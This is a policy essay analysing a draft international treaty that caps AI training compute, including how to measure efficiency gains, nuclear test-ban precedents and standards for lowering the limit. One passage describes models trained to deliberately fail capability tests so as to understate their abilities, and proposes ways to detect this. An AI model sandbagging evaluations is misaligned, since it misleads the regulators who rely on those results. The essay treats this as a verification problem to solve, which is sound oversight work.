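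The contest also uses very little compute. In 6.7 seconds, eight H100s can perform at most about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. Gundlach found similar gains on the contest's two model sizes, but both are small, at about 124 million and 350 million parameters. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Others have worked, such as Muon, a procedure for adjusting the parameters that contestants invented and developers later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A similar project, nanochat, accepts an improvement only if it works across several model sizes, and a treaty body could adopt that rule.

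### What the measurements would miss

Monitored runs can't reveal gains from banned methods. If the body never added a technique to its whitelist, these runs might show almost no progress even after a covert project had discovered something as valuable as the transformer. The measured gain would therefore be a lower bound on the gain a violator could achieve.

Such research might not need much hardware. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that only allows changes to the optimizer (the procedure for adjusting the parameters), the initial settings and similar choices. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory. The better agent cut the training steps needed from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. In August, Prime Intellect's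 *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* listed 2,726 steps for Anthropic's Fable 5, after just under nine days of work. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, could supply 14,000 hours in about five weeks, so a small cluster allows a lot of searching, although these gains were modest and the model is tiny.

The body could set up a closed research group, perhaps using AI agents, to find out how far efficiency might improve beyond the approved techniques. The result would give a rough idea of what a covert project might achieve. But Article VIII of the draft restricts this research. The body would also accumulate dangerous knowledge, which its staff could leak or take with them when they leave.

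Article X of the draft would spread the findings further, because it requires the body to give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance that it receives or generates. A new training method would probably qualify, and would then go to the two governments whose developers could use it most. The parties could amend the article so that the body shares measured gains but not the methods behind them. But both governments would then have to trust a number they couldn't fully check, a problem the draft tries to avoid by letting each verify independently.

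Testing only methods that others have already found would be safer because the body would create less dangerous knowledge, but its estimates would always lag behind the best covert work. The choice depends on how likely a covert project is to find a large improvement. If the research ban mostly works, testing known methods should be enough, with some allowance for undetected gains. If AI agents can make large discoveries on small clusters, the body would probably need its own research group despite the danger.

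Article X would also make it hard to keep tests secret, since the body might have to give them to both governments. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to answer them, causing the body to overestimate progress. A developer that wanted a higher limit could train its model to fail them. The body could check for both by comparing results on old and newly written tests, because a model trained on particular questions should behave differently on new ones.

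The body could also give a model with a suspiciously low score some extra training on similar tasks. If its score then rose much faster than that of a stored model with the same compute, the original score may have understated what the model could already do. None of these checks would reveal a method the developer never used in a monitored run. The body's own reference experiments are less vulnerable to deliberately poor results because its staff choose the methods, but those experiments would also miss any methods that developers had withheld.

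### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. It prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The treaty also illustrates the risk of agreeing on a limit without agreeing on how to measure compliance.

Analysts originally had to estimate the yields of nuclear tests from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. They converted the strength of the waves into a yield using a calibration curve from explosions of known size. Even for large explosions at the United States' own Nevada Test Site, *Statistical analysis of yield calibration curves at NTS* found a typical deviation of about 1.21-fold, so a 150-kiloton test could easily look like 124 or 182 kilotons.

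Weapon designers couldn't predict yields exactly either. As van der Vink and Paine explain, the treaty therefore allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, a provision known as the "whoops" clause.

The more serious problem was a systematic bias. The rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size sent a stronger signal from Kazakhstan. Anyone who applied the Nevada curve there without correction would overestimate the yield. Suppose a tenfold increase in yield raises the seismic magnitude by 0.8 and the geological difference adds 0.3. A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like a test of about 360 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that this kind of error had led to false accusations of Soviet cheating.

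*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough to verify compliance. The United States favoured CORRTEX, an on-site technique that measures how fast the shock wave expands through the rock near the explosion and requires access to the other country's test site. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined both whether the treaty was verifiable and whether the Soviet Union had complied.

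In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. This let analysts compare seismic estimates for the Soviet site with a direct measurement taken there. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used existing calibration curves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion of 14 September. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

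The parties to a compute treaty could run a similar joint calibration. The United States and China could each train a model using the same declared code and data while the other's inspectors watched. Outside analysts would estimate the compute and capability of both models without seeing the logs, and the inspectors would compare those estimates with the direct measurements. This could reveal errors such as the inflated public compute figures that Kaplan described. It would also show whether a calibration based on one developer's models works for another's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had to apply the relationship between compute and capability in Meta's models to everyone else's, much as analysts once applied the Nevada curve to Kazakhstan.

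The allowance for small breaches could also carry over. If efficiency improves threefold a year, exceeding the limit by 20% gives a developer only about two months of progress. Treating a rare overshoot of that size as an accident would weaken the limit only slightly, provided that inspectors could check the count and the developer had reported the overshoot.

Other parts of the precedent fit poorly. A kiloton is a fixed unit, so the 150-kiloton limit never had to fall to keep its original effect. The errors in yield estimates were also smaller. The illustrative bias of 0.3 in magnitude changes the yield by less than 2.5-fold, while published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ about twentyfold. Finally, foreign stations can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion, but a covert training run in a small building gives off no comparable signal. Remote measurement of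 AI progress would therefore depend mostly on models that developers had declared or released.

Measurement errors would also matter more under a compute treaty. A 180-kiloton test would have made little difference to two countries that already had thousands of warheads. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, which leaves much less room for errors that let a dangerous run go ahead. A compute treaty also could not wait 16 years for agreement on how to measure, because a limit frozen by a dispute would in effect loosen every year as algorithms improved. The parties would do better to hold the joint calibration before the treaty takes effect.

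## What evidence should be enough to lower the limit?

Even careful measurement would give the technical body a range of possible yearly gains. MIRI's draft names the people who decide whether that range justifies lowering the limit and gives them a deadline, but it doesn't specify how strong their evidence must be.

### The draft's revision clause

Under Article III, the technical body proposes changes to the limits through its Director-General. Where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them, and either of the Council's initial members, the United States and China, can block approval.

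The clause sets no standard of proof. It doesn't specify how likely or serious the risk must be, or require the Director-General to publish any evidence. Other parts of the draft are stricter. The Council needs "credible information" to inspect a suspected site, and a country that seizes or attacks another's AI hardware needs "credible evidence" of a violation. That country must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Scher and colleagues don't require such a statement for a change in the limit.

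The standard of evidence matters because lowering the limit has consequences under other articles. Article II assumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and Article XII allows military action, as a last resort, against such attempts. One official's decision to lower the limit could therefore put a country at risk of attack for a training run that would have been legal a month earlier.

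There is still a good reason for the power to act at once. A thousand H100s at full speed could complete two runs of 10^24 FLOP in thirty days, so a developer with a powerful new method could finish a dangerous model while the Council was still discussing it. Ordinary progress is much less urgent, since methods improve in thirty days by about 9% if the gain is threefold a year and by about 28% if it is 20-fold. The emergency power is mainly useful against sudden jumps, such as another discovery on the scale of the transformer.

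The veto is harder to defend because a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve, and either government can block the cut that would restore its effect. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it does not prevent this loosening.

### Five possible standards

The table shows how five standards would affect a limit of 10^24 FLOP after one year. One set of figures uses the preferred formula from the first version of the study by Ho and colleagues, and the other uses Scher's overall view of the catch-up gain.

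| Standard | When the limit falls | Limit after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly cut | Automatically, unless evidence shows a different rate | 3.3×10^23 if the treaty assumes threefold gains |
| Central estimate | After each yearly measurement | 3.7×10^23 (Ho and colleagues) or 5×10^22 (Scher) |
| Cautious end of the interval | After each yearly measurement | 1.6×10^23 (Ho and colleagues) or 5×10^21 (Scher) |
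| Reference capability | When a model trained under the limit matches a chosen stronger model | 10^24 until that happens |
| Reasonable security concern | When the Director-General thinks waiting is too risky | Any value |

The treaty could cut the limit by a fixed proportion each year, and a government that wanted a different rate would have to prove its case. The best argument for this is that a deadlock would not stop the limit from falling. Developers could also plan ahead. The main objection is that the schedule could be badly wrong for years. If the treaty assumed that methods improved threefold a year and they improved only 1.5-fold, the limit after five years would be 32 times lower than it needed to be.

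A government that challenges the schedule should rely on the total gain since the treaty began, because the same measurement error matters less over several years. Suppose each measured gain could be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, as in the last section's invented example of a yearly test. If the schedule assumes a threefold gain each year, a single year's result would contradict it only by falling below about 2.1-fold or rising above 4.3-fold. After three years the schedule would predict a total gain of 27-fold, and a government could detect an average yearly gain below 2.7-fold or above 3.4-fold despite the same error.

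Cutting the limit by the central estimate follows the evidence most directly. This standard errs equally often in both directions, and random errors tend to cancel if the body always divides the original limit by the total gain. It would also be the easiest standard to defend to two rival governments, since it favours neither strictness nor leniency. But it strikes the right balance only if cutting too little and cutting too much do equal harm. It also doesn't settle which estimate to use, and the two in the table give limits more than sevenfold apart.

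Faster progress calls for a lower limit, so the cautious choice is the fast end of the interval. Using it protects against the serious error of leaving the limit too high. It also gives developers a reason to share data, because better data would narrow the interval and lead to a smaller cut. The objection is that the worst evidence produces the deepest cuts. For example, the widest interval from Ho and colleagues has a fast end of about 10,000-fold a year. Applying the standard literally would reduce the limit to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 28 hours.

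The body could instead wait until a model trained under the limit reaches a reference capability, much as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. This standard relies on an observed event, and an early trigger need not be dangerous, because the draft lets people keep using many models stronger than those the limit allows. For example, if a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP matched DeepSeek-V3, the body would have direct evidence of a threefold efficiency gain at a capability level that people already had.

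A single comparison can mislead, though. If the body had relied on Scher's pair of Alibaba models, it would have cut the limit to about 9×10^22 FLOP within eight months, even though part of the newer model's higher score came from longer reasoning. An unusually inefficient reference model would also exaggerate the gain. The body could reduce this problem by using the other measure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which tracks how much capability improves at a fixed amount of compute. For runs at the limit, that is very close to what the body needs to know.

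The main objection to waiting until a model reaches a reference capability is that the model already exists when the body acts. This is acceptable while the reference is an old model that the treaty allows, but not once permitted runs have caught up with all the old models, because the next step would be a capability nobody has seen. Monitored developers may also use only approved techniques, so a covert project could pass the reference long before a permitted model did.

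The emergency clause comes closest to the last standard, a reasonable security concern. It lets the body act on secret intelligence, or on a discovery that nobody has had time to measure. But decisions made this way would be hard to review. A government could press the Director-General to lower the limit just as a rival was about to start an important run. The rival would then refuse approval when the thirty days ended, and both sides would trust the body's next alarm less.

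### The chance of a tenfold gain in one year

Suppose that models become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP with the methods in use when the treaty begins. A limit of 10^24 then leaves a tenfold safety margin, and a year of progress uses it up if methods improve more than tenfold. The estimate by Ho and colleagues gives the chance of this in four steps:

1. A tenfold gain in a year corresponds to a halving time of 12 / log₂(10), or about 3.6 months.
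2. Assume that the halving time has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 8.4 months.
3. A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations. The interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is (ln 14.3 − ln 4.5) / 3.92 = 0.295.
4. The critical halving time lies (ln 3.6 − ln 8.4) / 0.295, or about 2.9, standard deviations below the median. The chance of a value that low is about 0.2%.

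Scher's central estimate of the yearly gain is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. This implies about a 65% chance that the gain exceeds tenfold. An 80% interval covers 2.56 standard deviations, so on a base-10 logarithmic scale the standard deviation is (2.30 − 0.30) / 2.56 = 0.78. A tenfold gain is therefore (1.30 − 1) / 0.78 = 0.39 standard deviations below the centre.

The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates and for longer periods, assuming that the yearly rate stays constant.

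| Estimate | Chance that the margin is gone after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version, preferred formula | 0.2% | 30% | 81% |
| First version, ten best specifications | 11% | 45% | 70% |
| Published version, preferred formula | 13% | 64% | 89% |
| Ho's later judgement for Epoch AI | 50% | 82% | 89% |
| Scher's overall view | 65% | 85% | 89% |

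There is little reason to trust the 0.2% figure. It comes from the narrowest interval that Ho and colleagues published, which leaves out the uncertainty about which formula to use. Their corrected data raise the chance to 13%. The result also depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, so the distribution's shape matters. If the yearly gain is lognormal, rather than the halving time, the chance falls from 0.2% to about 1 in 40,000. A technical body could not reasonably rely on either 0.2% or 1 in 40,000.

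The estimates also measure different things. Scher's figure is for the catch-up gain, which would be more relevant if some model already had the dangerous capability. If no model had it yet, developers would have no stronger model to learn from, and 65% would probably be too high. All five estimates come from years when training runs kept growing, so progress under a limit could be slower. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold margin would last almost six years.

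A body unsure which estimate to trust could take a weighted average of them. If it gave Scher's view a weight of 10% and the 0.2% estimate a weight of 90%, the combined chance would be about 6.7%, nearly all of it due to Scher's view. The body would therefore need strong reasons to dismiss the higher estimates, not just a preference for the older study.

By the third year, the estimated chance that the margin is gone ranges from 70% to 89%. The choice of estimate therefore matters much more for whether to lower the limit this year than for whether to lower it within three years. The draft's review conference meets only every three years, and Scher and colleagues concede that this interval may need to be shorter.

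The example also assumes that the dangerous scale is known. If tenfold is only the best guess for the margin, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between twofold and fiftyfold, the chance of using it up in one year rises from 0.2% to about 16% on the slower estimates. On Scher's figures it barely changes, at about 62%. For someone who trusts the slower estimates, most of the risk therefore comes from not knowing the dangerous scale, and measuring efficiency cannot remove that uncertainty.

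### How the costs of error set the standard

The technical body can make two mistakes. It can leave the limit alone when methods have used up the margin, or it can lower the limit when they haven't. Call the harm from the first mistake L and the harm from the second K, and let p be the chance that the margin has gone. Lowering the limit does less expected harm when:

p × L > (1 − p) × K, which is the same as p > K / (K + L)

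If waiting too long and cutting unnecessarily are equally bad, the body should lower the limit when the chance that a cut is needed exceeds 50%. If waiting too long is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. In the example, a body that believed the 0.2% figure should lower the limit only if waiting too long were almost 500 times as bad as an unnecessary cut. At 11%, waiting too long would need to be only about eight times as bad. On Scher's figures, the body should lower the limit even if an unnecessary cut were almost twice as bad as waiting too long.

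Other regulators also have to decide how much evidence is enough to act. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026), a study of how to flag suspicious financial transactions, calculates the best threshold from the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases and from how common illicit activity is. It also measures the loss from keeping an old threshold as conditions change, by comparing it with the threshold that would have been best in hindsight. A treaty body could make the same comparison every few years to see which of its standards had worked best.

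The same reasoning determines how far to lower the limit. The next table gives the highest limit that would keep the chance of reaching the dangerous scale within a year to at most 10%, and the highest that would keep it to at most 1%.

| Estimate | Limit for a chance of at most 10% | Limit for a chance of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version, preferred formula | no cut needed | no cut needed |
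| First version, ten best specifications | 9.2×10^23 FLOP | 1.0×10^23 |
| Published version, preferred formula | 8.4×10^23 | 1.8×10^23 |
| Ho's later judgement for Epoch AI | 2.0×10^23 | 5.4×10^22 |
| Scher's overall view | 5.0×10^22 | 7.7×10^21 |

There are strong reasons to think L is much larger than K. Among the ways of losing control over AI, Barnett rates both continued algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. The largest open models fit into about one terabyte, so no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett recommends erring on the side of caution because people might not recognise the point of no return when it arrives.

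An unnecessary cut is easier to reverse, but it still stops projects and forces some legitimate research to end or move to smaller models. Both governments would have to agree to raise the limit again, so a mistaken cut could last for years. Repeated mistakes might also drive countries out of the treaty, which could do as much harm as a limit that was too high. Scher and colleagues raise part of this problem when they warn that overzealous officials could impose "misguided restrictions" with little or no benefit.

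L should not be so large that it overwhelms everything else. If the alternative is human extinction, almost any chance of it would justify almost any cut, and the limit would quickly fall to a level that inspectors couldn't enforce. The formula should also account for how much harm a cut would prevent. Suppose waiting too long were 99 times as bad as cutting too early, but a lower limit prevented only half of that harm because operators of hidden clusters ignored it. The body should then act at a probability of about 2% instead of 1%. Further cuts prevent less and less harm as the limit approaches what sixteen unmonitored chips can do.

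These considerations favour a fixed yearly cut for ordinary revisions, at a rate above the central estimate of efficiency gains. If governments then deadlocked, the limit would more likely be too low than too high, which is the less harmful mistake. They could still correct the rate once they had several years of measurements. The emergency power would remain for sudden jumps in efficiency, but it needs clearer conditions than those in the draft.

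### How existing rules revise limits under uncertainty

Several existing laws and treaties allow regulators to change a technical limit before the science is settled. They differ most in who must agree to the change and what happens without that agreement.

| Rule | Who can make the change | What the text asks for | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's emergency clause | The Director-General, for thirty days | A security risk from inaction | The old limit returns |
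| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The European Commission | A change that is necessary to reflect the state of the art | The change takes effect unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | A yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology | The old definition stays |
| Montreal Protocol | The member countries, by vote if consensus fails | A review of the available evidence at least every four years | The old schedule stays |
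| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | Each country, for its own rules | Pertinent information, further research and a review | The measure stays, but other countries can challenge it |

The European rule is the closest in subject. *Article 51* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act says that the Commission "shall" amend the Act's compute thresholds when necessary, and it names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. It doesn't say how the Commission should measure those improvements or how certain it must be. The safeguards are political. Under *Chapter XI* of the Act, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time or block an individual change, normally within three months.

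Loose evidence is tolerable for the EU AI Act's compute threshold because crossing it only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The threshold also has a different aim from MIRI's limit. It must "reflect the state of the art", so it may rise as the leading models grow, whereas MIRI's limit would have to fall to remain effective.

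California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the Department of Technology reviews the evidence each year and recommends whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make the change. The yearly reviews begin by 2027, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). This procedure may be good enough for a reporting law, but a treaty that had to respond to a sudden discovery couldn't wait for a legislature.

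The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for tightening a limit repeatedly. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using expert panels. Article 2 lets them tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a formal amendment. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds all parties. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

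The protocol also gives legal force to an estimated multiplier. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is how much damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of a reference chemical. Countries multiply the amounts they produce by these numbers to check whether they comply. The treaty describes the numbers as estimates based on existing knowledge and provides for regular revision. An efficiency multiplier for training compute would work in much the same way, but the efficiency of training methods keeps changing, while better research brings estimates of ozone-depleting potential closer to a fixed value because the chemicals don't change.

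Neither the majority vote nor the four-year cycle would transfer easily to a compute limit. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a limit they would have to enforce, and a threefold yearly efficiency gain would compound to 81-fold over four years.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures is a better model for the emergency clause. It governs food safety and animal and plant health rules that affect trade, which countries must normally base on a scientific risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a country adopt a provisional measure based on the relevant information available. The country must then seek the additional information needed for a fuller assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

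The organisation's judges have enforced these conditions. In 1999 Japan lost a case over its rules for testing imported fruit, partly because it had not looked for better evidence or reviewed the rules within a reasonable time. In a 2003 case about apples, the judges held that a government can invoke the article only when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate assessment of the risk, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. This matters for compute limits because the many estimates of the yearly gain disagree. A government opposed to a cut could call that ordinary uncertainty. A government in favour could reply that the risk cannot be adequately assessed while nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and this second argument seems stronger.

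MIRI's clause could adopt similar conditions without losing its speed. The Director-General would lower the limit at once, tell the Council what information the decision relied on, and name the measurement that would confirm or refute it. Thirty days could be enough for that measurement if the suspected jump is large. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed need about 23 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If a new method is ten times as efficient, it should match a stored reference model trained with that much compute using only about 10^23 FLOP, which takes the same chips just over two days. The body would need access to the method, which would be difficult to get if its only evidence were intelligence about a covert project.

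### Can compute carry legal weight?

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that any adjustment procedure can make them work. The best-known critique, machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that hard-coded thresholds are likely to fail (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

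Lowering the limit as methods improve addresses rapid algorithmic progress but not the uncertainty about how capability relates to risk. A treaty body can measure how much more capability the same compute produces than it did a year earlier, so the evidence for a cut can be fairly good even when the evidence for the original limit is weak. For example, the body could show that a limit of 3×10^23 FLOP permits about the same capability as the old limit of 10^24 did, without being able to show that either limit is safe.

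The main defence of thresholds is more modest than MIRI's proposal. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), argue that compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, since it correlates with capability and regulators can check it early. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it as a first filter to trigger notification and closer testing, not as the sole basis for deciding what safety measures a developer must take. *Beyond Training* likewise treats thresholds as a useful screen before training that has little effect afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite both Hooker and Heim and Koessler, but leave a full discussion of the dispute out of their report.

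Taken at face value, Heim and Koessler's argument supports the draft's Monitored Threshold, which triggers inspection, better than its Strict Threshold, which bans training. A wrongly drawn line does much less harm when it decides who faces more scrutiny than when it decides who is banned from training. This weakens the usual reply that all legal thresholds are crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides cases sharply, but it is discussing thresholds for scrutiny.

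The draft doesn't rely on compute alone. Article IV lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the Strict Threshold. It also lets the body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. These powers help correct for a limit that is too low or too high, so the body needs less evidence before it acts. If one new technique causes a sudden gain, the body can pause the runs that use it and leave the general limit alone. It would need to lower the limit for everyone only if the gain had spread too widely to isolate, or if it feared that developers outside the monitored facilities also had the technique.
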